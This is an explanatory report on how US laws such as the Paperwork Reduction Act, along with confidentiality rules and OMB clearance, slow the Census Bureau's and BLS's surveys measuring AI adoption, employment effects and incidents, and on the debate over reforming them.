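# Legal and procedural barriers to government measurement of AI's effects

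## What governments are trying to measure, and the legal steps involved

Government measurement of artificial intelligence (AI) means producing official figures on how many firms and workers use it, how it affects jobs and pay, and how often it causes harm. In the United States, the figures on use and jobs come mainly from two statistical agencies, the Census Bureau in the Commerce Department and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in the Labor Department. Both must meet legal requirements before they can send out a questionnaire or use another agency's records. Laws, most of them much older than ChatGPT, govern what an agency may ask, what it must promise respondents, which records it may combine and what it may publish. Other countries have similar laws, but the dispute over whether such laws make it harder to measure AI has gone furthest in the US.

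### Adoption, effects on work, and incidents

Estimates of AI adoption, the share of firms or people using AI, depend on how the survey question is worded. The Census Bureau has tracked adoption among firms since September 2023 through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which goes out every two weeks. *AI and Employment*, by the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), recounts the results. At the start, 3.7 percent of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods and services, and by late 2025 about 10 percent did. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the new wording raised the share to about 18 percent. The wording changed again in October 2026 because of an executive order. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), reports that the form now asks whether a business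 uses "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called AI.

The answer also depends on whether the agency asks firms or workers. In August 2026, about a fifth of firms reported using AI. That month, CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reported Census Bureau data in which about 55 percent of workers said they used it on the job. Both figures can be right, because the firm figure counts each firm once, whatever its size, and large firms use AI more. In Willison's averages of six survey rounds up to October 2026, 41 percent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23 percent of firms with fewer than five.

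Effects on work are harder to measure, because researchers have to estimate what would have happened without AI. They often start from AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist, and check whether workers in more exposed occupations have fared worse than others. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has published exposure groupings in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that among new graduates from the most exposed college majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. But exposure does not measure use, and exposed workers may differ from others in other ways. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Nathan Goldschlag's survey of the field for the Economic Innovation Group,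 a US research organisation, cites work by Lambert and Schindler in which work-from-home policies predicted the fall in early-career hiring better than AI did.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does, although each law that uses the term defines it differently. Business surveys collect almost no information about incidents. The most relevant item on the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) form lets a firm say that it does not plan to use AI because earlier use did not meet expectations. Incident counts instead rely on reports from companies, users or journalists, and therefore depend on whether any law requires companies to report.

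### Where the figures come from

Governments can use surveys, administrative data and company data. In a survey such as the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), the Bureau can ask whatever it wants to know, including things not found in existing records. But firms may ignore the survey, and according to Goldschlag only 10 to 15 percent respond.

Administrative data are records that an agency makes while running a programme. Employers file quarterly reports on their workers' pay so that states can run unemployment insurance, and the Census Bureau uses these filings to produce the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which show hiring, departures and earnings about three quarters later. Nearly every employer must file, so the data cover enough workers for detailed breakdowns. But they contain only what the programme needed. Most states do not collect a worker's occupation,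 and no state's payroll filing includes the reason a job disappeared.

Companies hold a third stock of data, gathered in the course of business. Ramp, an expense-management firm, publishes an index of the share of its customers that pay for AI services. Purchases are hard evidence of use, and Ramp sees them quickly. But its customers are not typical businesses, which is one reason its figure for February 2026 was 48 percent when BTOS showed 18 percent. A company can also stop publishing its data at any time.

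Seven federal surveys matter most for measuring AI's effects. Goldschlag describes most of them, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) adds detail on BTOS and the two BLS surveys of employers. BTOS has by far the shortest delay of the business surveys that ask about AI, about two weeks according to *Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* (Boettcher, 2024).

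| Survey | Who answers | How often | Publication lag | Asks about AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual Business Survey (Census) | 300,000 to 850,000 firms, depending on the year | Yearly | About two years | In some years |
| BTOS (Census) | 1.2 million firms, in panels of about 200,000 | Every two weeks | About two weeks | Yes, with longer supplements in 2023–24 and 2025–26 |
| Annual Integrated Economic Survey (Census) | Firms across most sectors | Yearly | Over two years; in mid-2026 the latest data were for 2023 | AI spending, planned for the 2025 wave |
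| Current Population Survey (BLS and Census) | More than 65,000 households | Monthly | Under a month | No |
| American Time Use Survey (BLS and Census) | One person from each sampled household that has finished the Current Population Survey | Interviews all year, results yearly | About six months | Not in the core diary, which covers activities rather than tools |
| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, or JOLTS (BLS) | A sample of workplaces | Monthly | Just over a month | No |
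| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (BLS) | Hundreds of thousands of workplaces | Yearly | About a year | No |

The monthly job surveys do not cover AI use, and the surveys that do cover it do not count jobs by occupation. Combining them helps only to a limited extent, because the Current Population Survey has too few respondents to track a group as narrow as programmers aged 22 to 25. The occupational survey is much bigger, but each of its estimates pools three years of answers, so it can show change in an occupation only over three-year periods. Results from even a short survey can take months to publish. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026), the Census Bureau surveyed households about AI for ten days in June 2025 and published the answers in April 2026.

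### One question, from idea to published number

For a government official, asking employers "Did AI change your headcount?" and publishing the resulting figure can involve six legal steps.

1. The agency needs authority to ask, meaning a statute that covers the subject and the people it wants to question.
2. It needs clearance, which is approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) under the Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA), before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or organisations.
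3. It gives a confidentiality pledge, a promise with legal force about who will see the answers and what they will use them for.
4. If it wants to compare the answers with payroll or tax records, it needs permission to link them, under whichever laws and agreements control those records.
5. If a private company holds data that would help, the agency must arrange a purchase of outside data, or a gift of them, on terms that settle what it may do with them.
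6. Before it publishes anything, it applies release rules, which make it withhold or blur any figure that could identify a respondent.

The Census Bureau has asked almost this question in the AI supplements to BTOS: "how did the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) affect this business's total employment?" Firms can answer that it increased, decreased or did not change. The Bureau cites sections 131 and 182 of Title 13, the census law, as its authority, and tells firms that answering is voluntary. Its pledge to firms is based on section 9 of the same law, which requires it to keep their answers confidential and use them only to produce statistics. BLS makes a similar promise under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA).

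Clearance is the step with the best-documented dates. A draft of the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2024) with the AI supplement is dated 20 December 2024. On 23 December, The Census Project's *Proposed Revisions to the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BOTS)* (2024) reported that the Bureau wanted comments on its revisions by 18 February 2025. On 21 February the Bureau had a new version marked "Subject to OMB approval", and PolicyRisk's *Census Wants to Keep Asking Businesses About the Future* (2025) dates a second public notice to 31 March. The finished form, from July 2025, carries an OMB number that expires on 31 May 2028. Since OMB approves a survey for three years at most, approval probably came around the end of May 2025. The questions went to firms from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, and the results came out on 7 May, according to the Census Bureau's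 *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). The process took more than sixteen months from the first notice to the published results.

Tabarrok reports that 2.3 percent of firms said AI had increased their employment, 2.0 percent said it had decreased it, and 95.7 percent reported no change. Two years earlier, the first supplement had produced nearly the same split (2.8, 2.6 and 94.6 percent). Weighting firms by their number of employees hardly changes the results.

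The figures do not show how many jobs the firms added or cut, because the Bureau did not ask for a count. To measure this, the Bureau would have to link each firm's answer to its payroll records, which states supply under separate agreements. Goldschlag recommends this link. He would also like AI companies to share lists of their business customers, so that the Bureau could identify firms that use AI without relying on the firms' own reports. The release rules also reduce the detail available. He calculates that about 28 percent of the state-level BTOS figures are missing because publishing them might expose a respondent.

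A more basic problem is that an employer may not know the answer. The Congressional Research Service points to a precedent from the early 2000s, when BLS asked employers what had caused their mass layoffs. From 2004 through 2011, employers attributed an average of 11,000 job losses a year to work moving abroad. Economists who later compared industries found that rising imports from China were associated with the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year in the same period. An employer who loses orders to a foreign competitor sees falling sales, not offshoring, and the same could happen with AI. The BTOS form makes this problem worse because firms that report no use of AI skip the headcount question. A translation agency that has lost its clients to chatbots but uses no AI itself would never be asked that question. Employers may also misreport AI's effect, either blaming it for layoffs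 that had more ordinary causes or playing it down to avoid alarming their staff. The BTOS result is therefore good evidence that few firms using AI have noticed an effect on their own headcount, but much weaker evidence about employment as a whole.

### Who is asking for better data

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub that would "lead a sustained Federal effort" to evaluate AI's impact on the labour market (quoted in GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*). The plan also called on the statistical agencies to study the subject. Nine months later the hub had not opened, but an official promised it within "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). The Department of Labor's *AI workforce hub* page describes a research laboratory that will combine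 public and private data. It lists 41 founding partners that have committed to share data and insights, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Walmart, LinkedIn and Ramp.

Congress followed with its 2026 appropriations, whose explanatory statement "encourages BLS to evaluate the impact of artificial intelligence on the economy", including jobs lost, created and displaced. This directive is in the statement rather than the act itself, and it gives BLS no new power to ask questions or obtain records.

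On 5 March 2026, nine U.S. senators, led by the Democrat Mark Warner and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to the heads of the Labor Department, BLS and the Census Bureau that federal data on AI lag significantly behind private sources. They asked for an AI supplement to the Current Population Survey and for a new group of young people in the National Longitudinal Survey, which follows the same individuals for years. They also wanted JOLTS to record the occupations and pay of people whom firms hire and lose, and the number of hires, job postings and layoffs directly related to AI. Goldschlag supports adding AI questions to JOLTS but thinks data on occupations should come from unemployment insurance records, which are far larger and could supply it with less work for employers. The senators also urged the agencies to link data with one another and to work with private partners. They did not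 mention the PRA or the confidentiality laws, although new questions need clearance and linked data need permission.

The demand has continued. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) reported that on 2 December 2026 a task force convened by the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, included labour data among 19 recommendations. The task force urged government, industry and others to design or implement them, ideally within 12 to 24 months.

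Those who want better figures disagree about which legal steps to change. Some would shorten clearance, because AI can change a good deal while a questionnaire waits for approval. Others defend the review and the testing that goes with it, arguing that a badly worded question produces a wrong number even if it is approved quickly. Some would ask employers less and make more use of the tax and payroll records the government already holds. Opponents want to keep those records separate, since people supplied them for a different purpose and may stop cooperating if agencies reuse them. Among those who want data from companies, some trust firms to volunteer it, as the hub's partners have promised to do, while others want Congress to require it. Supporters of mandatory incident reporting doubt that companies will otherwise disclose their failures, while critics fear that loose definitions will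 produce a lot of paperwork but little knowledge.

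## The case for shortening survey clearance

The Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA) ordinarily makes a federal agency wait at least three months between proposing new questions and asking them. Reformers think most of that wait is wasted. The most detailed case is made in *How to fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* (2025) by Alexander Mechanick, an analyst at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, who used to work in the office that reviews agencies' proposed questions. He and other reformers use evidence from all kinds of federal paperwork, including benefit forms and websites, and some of it applies to AI surveys better than the rest.

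### What the law requires

The ten "persons" who trigger the PRA can be individuals, companies, universities or state governments, and the law applies even if answering is voluntary. The exemptions are narrow and don't cover statistical surveys. *Paperwork Reduction Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States, lists exemptions for criminal matters, investigations of particular people or firms, compulsory demands in antitrust cases, and intelligence work.

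The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes comments for 60 days. It considers the comments, revises the plan if it wants to, and submits it to OMB. It then publishes a second notice, which opens at least 30 more days of comment. OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the plan, and OMB must approve or refuse it within 60 days of submission. Approval lasts at most three years. To continue the survey after that, the agency must repeat the whole process before the approval expires.

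The 60-day limit on OMB is hard to enforce in practice. If OMB misses it, section 3507 of the Act allows the agency to treat the questions as approved, but only for up to a year. The agency would have to claim that right against the office that reviews its budget and regulations and whose goodwill it will need for the next survey. Mechanick notes that reviews can run long when OIRA's small staff has too many routine renewals to get through.

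OMB gives every approved collection a control number, which the form must display. If a form has no valid number, the government generally cannot penalise anyone for ignoring it, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges in its notices. An agency that skipped clearance for a compulsory survey would therefore lose the power to compel answers. A voluntary survey carries no penalty for not answering, but sending it without clearance would still break the law.

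Most of the clearance process is older than the PRA. Congress wrote the ten-person rule into the Federal Reports Act of 1942, after years of complaints from businesses about New Deal questionnaires. When the Federal Trade Commission failed to finish its investigations of the oil and gas industries after the 1973 oil embargo, critics blamed OMB's review of its questionnaires, although the Commission itself played down the review's effect on its work. Congress then exempted the independent regulators from OMB review. The PRA of 1980 created OIRA and strengthened OMB's role again. Congress added the 60-day notice only in 1995, when it rewrote the PRA and placed the new period before the existing 30-day one.

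### The time-use questions on AI

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) is now taking a set of AI questions through this process. It wants to add them as a temporary module at the end of the American Time Use Survey interview, in which people account for everything they did over 24 hours. The module would record whether people have used AI tools and for which tasks. Combined with these time diaries, the answers would let researchers compare AI use across occupations and see how it relates to time spent on work, education, housework and leisure. No federal survey currently does this, according to the BLS notice quoted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026). BLS plans to ask the questions for two years from January 2027.

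The survey already has clearance, but the module counts as a new collection and has to start from the beginning. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 2026) published the first notice on 10 July 2026 and took comments until 8 September. The table shows two possible timelines after that. In the first, BLS has nothing to revise and submits its plan the day after comments close. In the second, it works at the pace of the survey's last renewal, when the second notice came 90 days after the first. The first notice appeared on 28 March 2025, and PRIA's *Labor Wants to Keep Asking How Americans Spend Their Days* (2025) dates the second to 26 June.

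| Step | Fastest the law allows | At the pace of the 2025 renewal |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | 10 July 2026 | 10 July 2026 |
| First comment period ends | 8 September | 8 September |
| Submission to OMB and second notice | 9 September | 8 October |
| Second comment period ends, and OMB may approve | 9 October | 9 November |
| OMB's 60 days run out | 8 November | 7 December |

The earliest possible approval date was therefore about 9 October 2026, 91 days after the first notice. A real agency would take somewhat longer, partly because the Federal Register usually takes three business days to print a notice. Either schedule would have left time before January.

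Searches in early December 2026 found no second notice and no OMB decision, though a recent one might not be searchable yet. If BLS had not yet published the second notice and did so on Monday 7 December, comments would run until 6 January and OMB could take until 5 February. The module would then miss the first interviews of the year. The Act doesn't limit the time between an agency's two notices. For the National Compensation Survey, which covers pay and benefits, BLS published the first notice on 16 July 2025 and the second more than five months later, in 2026.

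### What reformers say the wait costs

Mechanick estimates that approval takes an average of nine months from a finished draft. The estimate seems to date from about 2012, and nobody appears to have published a newer one. Clearance for the AI supplement to BTOS, the Census Bureau's business survey, probably took about five months from the first notice. That count excludes the time the Bureau spent on the questions before the notice, so it doesn't conflict with Mechanick's estimate.

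Most comment periods draw no comments. Using a random sample of collections that OMB had approved in May 2004, Congress's audit office, the GAO, estimated that 7 percent of the 60-day notices had drawn any comment. In a 2012 report, Stuart Shapiro, a Rutgers University scholar of regulation, found that 8.7 percent of active collections had received comments the last time agencies submitted them. Stuart Buck of the Good Science Project, a research-policy group, cites Shapiro's finding that 7 percent of requests taking the public under 10,000 hours in total got a comment, compared with 16 percent of the most burdensome requests.

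These numbers are strong evidence against requiring two rounds of comment on every routine form, but weaker evidence against requiring them for new survey questions on AI. Most of the thousands of requests that OMB receives each year (5,210 in 2022, by Buck's count) have nothing to do with statistics, and Mechanick himself singles out statistical surveys as the kind of collection on which outside experts may have something useful to add. The time-use notice also got more attention than most. The trade publication FedScoop covered it in *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026), and the District of Columbia Sociological Society urged its readers to respond.

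But attention does not always lead to changes. Commenters on the time-use survey have asked BLS to add questions, and one wanted it to interview everyone over 15 in each household instead of one person. BLS answered that it could not afford to expand the survey, but that an outside sponsor could pay for a module.

Much of the nine months passes inside the agency, before OMB sees anything. Mechanick blames the incentives of agency lawyers. A lawyer might get into trouble for wrongly letting a questionnaire skip clearance, but almost certainly won't for putting an exempt one through the full process. OMB has tried to correct this with nine memos since 2010. In 2016 it told agencies they could generally watch people try out a form or website without clearance. Some agency officials went on saying the opposite for years, and in 2024 OMB repeated the point in another memo, which it tested on readers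 before issuing. OMB's guidance does not bind the courts, so a cautious lawyer can still find a reason to disregard it, even though people rarely challenge an information collection in court.

Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, gives an example in *Recoding America*, which Buck quotes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau asked OIRA for permission to continue some research into its financial education programmes. OIRA put the request out for two months of public comment, and the research had to stop in the meantime. Pahlka writes that the PRA "has often functioned as a ban on user research". Her complaint is partly about how agencies read the law, since OMB regards much of this research as exempt. But the Act does cover the time-use module, because BLS wants to put identical questions to thousands of people, so a less cautious reading of the law would not have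 avoided the two notices.

Mechanick expects a shorter legal minimum to shorten agencies' internal reviews too. An agency now gains little by hurrying its own review, because four or five months of notices and OMB review still follow. If the whole process could take one or two months, managers would have a reason to remove extra layers of review. This is plausible, but most of the time savings he hopes for depend on this prediction about how officials would behave.

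Survey clearance may do the most harm by keeping agencies from attempting surveys at all. Joseph Condon, a former government researcher whom Buck quotes, worked on projects that relied on individual interviews and anecdotes because a survey would have taken too long to clear. He also recalls surveys that took several years to approve. Brookings' *Reduce government bureaucracy?* (2017) said that government experts mention the PRA more often than any other barrier to evaluating federal programmes. All of this evidence is testimony, and there is no list of abandoned surveys to check it against. Mechanick thinks the losses are probably immense but concedes that they are difficult to quantify. Shapiro put the direct cost of running the process, in staff time and Federal Register fees, at only $7 million to $10 million a year.

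Some delays cause a permanent loss of data. Andy Feldman and Naomi Goldstein, two former federal officials, give the example of a new job training programme for veterans. Clearance may delay the evaluation until a year or more after the programme begins, when it is too late to record how the veterans were doing beforehand. AI raises the same problem on a larger scale. BLS hopes its module will capture early patterns of adoption, but more than half of workers were already using AI on the job by August 2026. Clearance explains only a small part of this delay. BLS published its first notice more than three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, so shortening clearance by three months in 2026 would still have left those years unmeasured.

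A long process also forces an agency to decide early what it will ask. Sara Meyers argues in *The Paperwork Reduction Act Doesn't Reduce Paperwork* (2026) that agencies often have to file their plans well before they have settled the details of a programme. Questions about AI could go out of date in that time. BLS chose its subjects by July 2026 for interviews that will run until the end of 2028, and people's use of AI tools may have changed a lot by then.

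### What the proposed amendments would save

Mechanick proposes six amendments to the Act. The table applies each to the time-use questions, counting from 9 October 2026, the earliest approval date under current law.

| Amendment | Most it could save | Would it apply to the time-use questions? |
|---|---|---|
| OMB may approve a collection for five years instead of three | 0 days | Yes, but the module will run for only two years |
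| An agency may skip public comment on a continuing collection if it regularly updates the form in response to users | 91 days | Doubtful, since changing the questions midway would spoil comparisons over time |
| One 30-day comment period replaces the two, and OMB reviews the plan at the same time | 61 days | Yes |
| OMB may waive comment when it is "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", the test that already applies to regulations | 91 days | Doubtful, because BLS planned the module half a year ahead |
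| OMB may exempt whole categories, with clearly voluntary collections going through in five business days | 84 days | Probably not, because he would leave out collections whose statistical methods need review |
| Congress writes OMB's existing shortcuts into the Act | 0 days | No change |

Only the single comment period would clearly have helped. Comments would have closed on 9 August, and OMB would have had to decide by 8 September, the day the first of the two periods actually ended. Mechanick estimates that this change alone would remove more than two-thirds of the time needed to approve a collection. That is true of the legal minimum, which would fall from 91 days to 30. But the 61 days saved are less than a quarter of the nine-month average, and the rest of a two-thirds cut would have to come from agencies shortening their own reviews.

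The shorter period would also mean losing some comments. The District of Columbia Sociological Society posted its call for responses on 29 July, 19 days after the notice appeared. A 30-day limit would have left its readers 11 days to comment instead of the 41 they had under the present law.

Five-year approvals would help more with surveys that have no end date. The current BTOS approval expires at the end of May 2028, and under Mechanick's amendment it could have lasted until 2030. He calculates that the change could cut the number of approvals by up to 40 percent, which would leave OIRA's staff more time for new proposals such as the time-use module. The amendment might therefore indirectly speed up the approval of AI questions, though nobody can calculate in advance by how much.

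Buck, following Feldman and Goldstein, would go further and raise the threshold from ten people to 1,000. This would exempt many small studies from clearance, such as a questionnaire for a few hundred workers at firms that have just adopted AI. The main surveys would still need clearance because they are too large. The time-use survey has 8,520 respondents a year, according to its 2025 renewal notice in the Federal Register, and BTOS is far larger. Mechanick opposes raising the threshold even to 50. He points out that an agency could then send a demanding questionnaire to all 50 states, or to every major AI company in the country, without OMB reviewing it first.

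Buck also wants Congress to exempt voluntary requests. He argues that the Act protects people from penalties, and that ignoring a voluntary survey carries none. The time-use survey is voluntary, so the exemption would save it the full 91 days. Shapiro objects that people often believe voluntary government forms are compulsory, and that most voluntary collections are statistical, which is where OIRA's review is most useful. Mechanick accepts both points, so his fast track covers only requests that are clearly voluntary and need no check of their statistical methods.

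OMB could save time without waiting for Congress, if Shapiro is right about its powers. In 2012 he recommended that OMB let a few agencies review their own collections when these take the public less than 100,000 hours in total and raise no new legal, policy or methodological issues. OMB would audit the results after two years and then decide whether to extend the arrangement. The time-use module would fall far below the hour limit. Even if it took each person ten minutes, the whole sample would spend about 1,400 hours a year on it. It is less clear whether the module would raise new methodological issues, since its questions would be the first federal ones to link AI use to a time diary.

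The reformers disagree most about whether OMB should review collections at all. Pahlka and Marina Nitze, a former chief technology officer at the Department of Veterans Affairs, would end central review and build up agencies' own skills instead, according to the Niskanen Center's comparison of the proposals. Mechanick would keep central review and concentrate it on the most important collections. Shapiro, writing in the winter of 2025–26, wants the administration to reinvigorate the Act and use it against needless paperwork.

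BLS could probably manage without central review better than most agencies because it employs trained survey designers, whom agencies that mainly run programmes often lack. Abolishing the review is therefore easier to defend for the time-use module than for a questionnaire about AI from a department that rarely conducts surveys.

### What Congress has done instead

Congress has not meaningfully reformed the Act since 1995, according to Shapiro, and no member appears to have introduced a bill in 2025 or 2026 to overhaul it. Legislators have preferred to exempt individual programmes. Mechanick (2025), in *Don't just poke holes in the PRA*, counted 56 bills containing such exemptions from 2013 to 2018 and 241 from 2019 to 2024. Congress enacted 8 from the first period and 16 from the second, so the share that became law fell from about 14 percent to 7 percent.

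Lawmakers are still proposing exemptions for individual offices. On 21 July 2025 the House passed *H. R. 3351* (2025), which would exempt the Advocate for Small Business Capital Formation at the Securities and Exchange Commission from clearance. Two senators introduced a companion bill, the *Improving Access to Small Business Information Act* (2025), that December.

Congress could do the same for surveys about AI. It encouraged BLS to study AI's effects in its 2026 appropriations but granted no exemption, and the time-use module went through the ordinary process. An exemption would have saved the full 91 days. Mechanick objects to such exemptions because nobody keeps a list of the exempted collections, so OMB cannot tell when two agencies are asking for nearly the same information. Such duplication could easily happen with AI, since the Census Bureau already asks firms and workers about their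 use of it and BLS is about to start.

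## The case for keeping review and testing

Defenders of the Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA) fear that exemptions and shortcuts would lead to more duplicate questions. They also argue that agencies need time to test whether people understand a question, and that questions about AI are unusually easy to misunderstand.

### What central review catches

AI questions could easily pile up on the same firms. Goldschlag wants them every year on the Annual Business Survey, more often on BTOS and for the first time on JOLTS, and the Census Bureau plans to ask about AI spending on a fourth survey. Each survey has its own purpose, so no survey team has much reason to drop its questions. The combined burden is heaviest for small firms. Mechanick notes that they tend to lack compliance staff, so a form that is easy for a large company can put them at a disadvantage. He quotes the technologist Erie Meyer,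 who thought of the librarians who help people fill in such forms when she heard a senior engineer on a first government project propose to "add a bunch of questions that would produce interesting data".

Mechanick gives several examples of reviews that cut paperwork. OIRA noticed that 95 percent of the inspection reports that commercial drivers filed on their vehicles listed no defects. It raised this with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, and a December 2014 rule ended the requirement to file a report when there was nothing wrong. In another case, Customs and Border Protection and the Coast Guard each required commercial ships to submit data when they entered and left the United States. OIRA reviews both agencies' forms, so it saw the overlap and worked with Customs to remove it.

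Both cases involved compulsory reports, so cutting a form saved people work they could not refuse. BTOS is voluntary, and most firms do not respond. For AI surveys, the stronger argument for limiting questions is that a longer form may drive away some of the firms that still answer.

Mechanick concedes that reviews like these are a minority. He cites Shapiro's rough estimate that OMB improves a few hundred collections a year out of a few thousand, and he calculates that about 30 percent of reviews from 2021 to 2024 were renewals with no changes. But statistical surveys are among the collections that benefit from review. The OIRA official who handles an agency's forms would usually consult the office's own statisticians about a new survey, who can object to a poor sample or a badly designed question.

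Review can also make agencies use the same definitions. Agencies often prefer their own categories, because whoever later tries to combine the data has to deal with the mismatch. OIRA can require common categories as a condition of its approval. The industry codes that all federal surveys share came from this kind of central coordination.

Review has not yet produced a common definition of AI. The 2023 Annual Business Survey and the BTOS supplement of 2023–24 defined AI differently, although the same bureau ran them and OMB reviewed both. Shared categories are also slow to change. According to the AEA Committee on Economic Statistics' *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary of a meeting of 40 economists and other experts, only one industry code mentions AI and no occupation code does. The government does not expect to finish revising the occupation codes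 until 2028.

### Why questions about AI need testing

In cognitive testing, an interviewer goes through draft questions with a respondent to find out how the respondent understands each one. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024) for the second BTOS supplement on AI was designed to find out whether firms could answer the questions as intended, which questions caused trouble, and how to fix them.

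People may use AI without knowing it when it is built into specialised software, and Goldschlag warns that a survey will then count too few users. A survey could also count too many. Search engines now return answers written by AI, so the AEA Committee on Economic Statistics expects that all businesses may soon say they use it. A firm that has rebuilt its operations around AI would then give the same answer as one whose staff look things up online. For years the Census Bureau limited its question to AI used in producing goods and services, which screened out casual searches but could also miss a firm that had automated its hiring.

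Definitions also age. The table compares three that Goldschlag reproduces from Census Bureau surveys.

| Survey | What it defined | Definition | Some of the examples given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual Business Survey, 2019 (used again in 2023) | AI | "a branch of computer science and engineering devoted to making machines intelligent" | Speech recognition, machine vision, recommender systems |
| BTOS supplement, 2023–24 | AI | Computer systems and software "able to perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence" | Machine learning, virtual agents, data analytics |
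| BTOS supplement, 2025–26 | Generative AI | AI that "uses prompts or other inputs to create text, images, music, videos, or code" | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude |

An online shop that recommends products to its customers counted as using AI under the 2019 definition, which names recommender systems. The same software is not generative AI under the 2025–26 definition, though that supplement also asked about AI in general. In 2023–24, a firm that only analysed its sales figures could have thought it used AI because of the term "data analytics". A shopkeeper can recognise product names such as ChatGPT much more easily than "a branch of computer science", but product names will date faster. The AEA committee therefore advises agencies to avoid jargon, ask about broad types of technology and test the wording before using it.

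The Census Bureau's testing plan included few of the companies that might be using AI without knowing it. The Bureau drew its interviewees from the Annual Business Survey and gave priority to companies that had said they used AI, adding only a small number that had not. Such interviews are a good way to find out whether the detailed questions work, but a poor way to find out how many firms wrongly answer no.

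Every improvement in wording also breaks the series, as the BTOS change of November 2025 did. The Annual Business Survey has been even less steady. In 2018 and 2021 it asked about five AI-related technologies over the previous year, but in 2019 and 2023 it asked about AI itself over the previous three years. As a result, researchers have no consistent measure for 2018 to 2024.

An agency could protect the series by asking some firms the old question and others the new one for a few rounds. A BTOS panel of 200,000 firms yields roughly 20,000 to 30,000 answers, which is enough to produce a national figure for each question. But the split would leave fewer answers for each state's figures, many of which the Bureau already has to withhold.

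How much the delay matters depends on what the question is for. The AEA committee's summary argues that AI's main effects on productivity and employment will appear over the medium to long term, so a slower but fuller survey is "worth the wait". But Goldschlag points out that the longer a firm has used AI, the harder it becomes for its managers to separate AI's effects from those of everything else they changed at the same time. Questions that ask employers how AI affected their headcount are therefore best asked early.

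### The rules for statistical agencies, and how long they take

OMB's statistical policy directives apply in addition to the PRA. Directive No. 2 sets standards for surveys and requires agencies to pretest any survey components they have not already used successfully. Directive No. 3 covers the release of major economic indicators, such as the monthly jobs report, and Directive No. 4 covers other statistical publications. Both require agencies to announce release dates in advance, so that officials cannot time a release according to whether the numbers are good or bad.

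The Office of Management and Budget's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), known as the Trust Regulation, protects 16 statistical agencies from interference by the departments they belong to. The Labor Department, for example, must let the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) choose its own methods, decide when to publish, and release figures without anyone outside BLS clearing the content. BLS alone decides who may see confidential answers. The regulation took effect on 10 December 2024, and each department's inspector general must check compliance at least every three years, starting no earlier than 10 December 2026.

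Enforcement looks weak. *The Public Trust Rule Turns One* (Wogan, 2025) reports that Nancy Potok, a former chief statistician of the United States, asked what would happen if a department did not comply. She thought pressure from data users, who can complain to Congress, had been the most effective oversight.

These safeguards add very different amounts of time.

| Safeguard | Time added before a new AI figure comes out |
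|---|---|
| Survey standards (Directive No. 2) | No fixed period, but new questions need a pretest |
| Release rules (Directives No. 3 and 4) | None before the survey; a finished figure waits for its announced date |
| Trust Regulation | None; it removes a possible delay by ruling out clearance by the parent department |
| Cognitive testing | Six to seven months for the 2025–26 BTOS supplement, mostly during clearance |
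| Unbroken series | None if the wording stays the same; a new wording needs at least two rounds to show a trend |

The figure for testing covers the period from the draft interview protocol, dated 23 December 2024, to the finished form of July 2025. The Census Bureau interviewed firms under a standing approval for pretesting, so the interviews needed no public notices of their own. OMB approved the survey on 29 May 2025, on condition that the Bureau submit the final AI questions after testing. Testing and the revisions that followed therefore added only one or two months after OMB's approval.

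### Independence and the dismissal of the BLS commissioner

Defenders of review also see it as protection against questions written for political ends. An administration could easily be tempted to slant figures on AI and jobs. Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* reports that Keith Sonderling, the acting labour secretary, expects AI to change and create jobs more than destroy them. Another administration might hope for the opposite result. A survey that asked employers only about jobs created, or only about layoffs, would produce figures that suit one side.

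The PRA's public notices would give opponents of such a survey time to organise, even if the agency could ignore their objections. Robles (2026) reported in *Inside Commerce efforts to break data siloes and improve integrity* that in September 2026 a Commerce Department official encouraged people to comment on a proposed census overhaul. The proposal would eliminate questions about race and change whom the census counts as living in the country.

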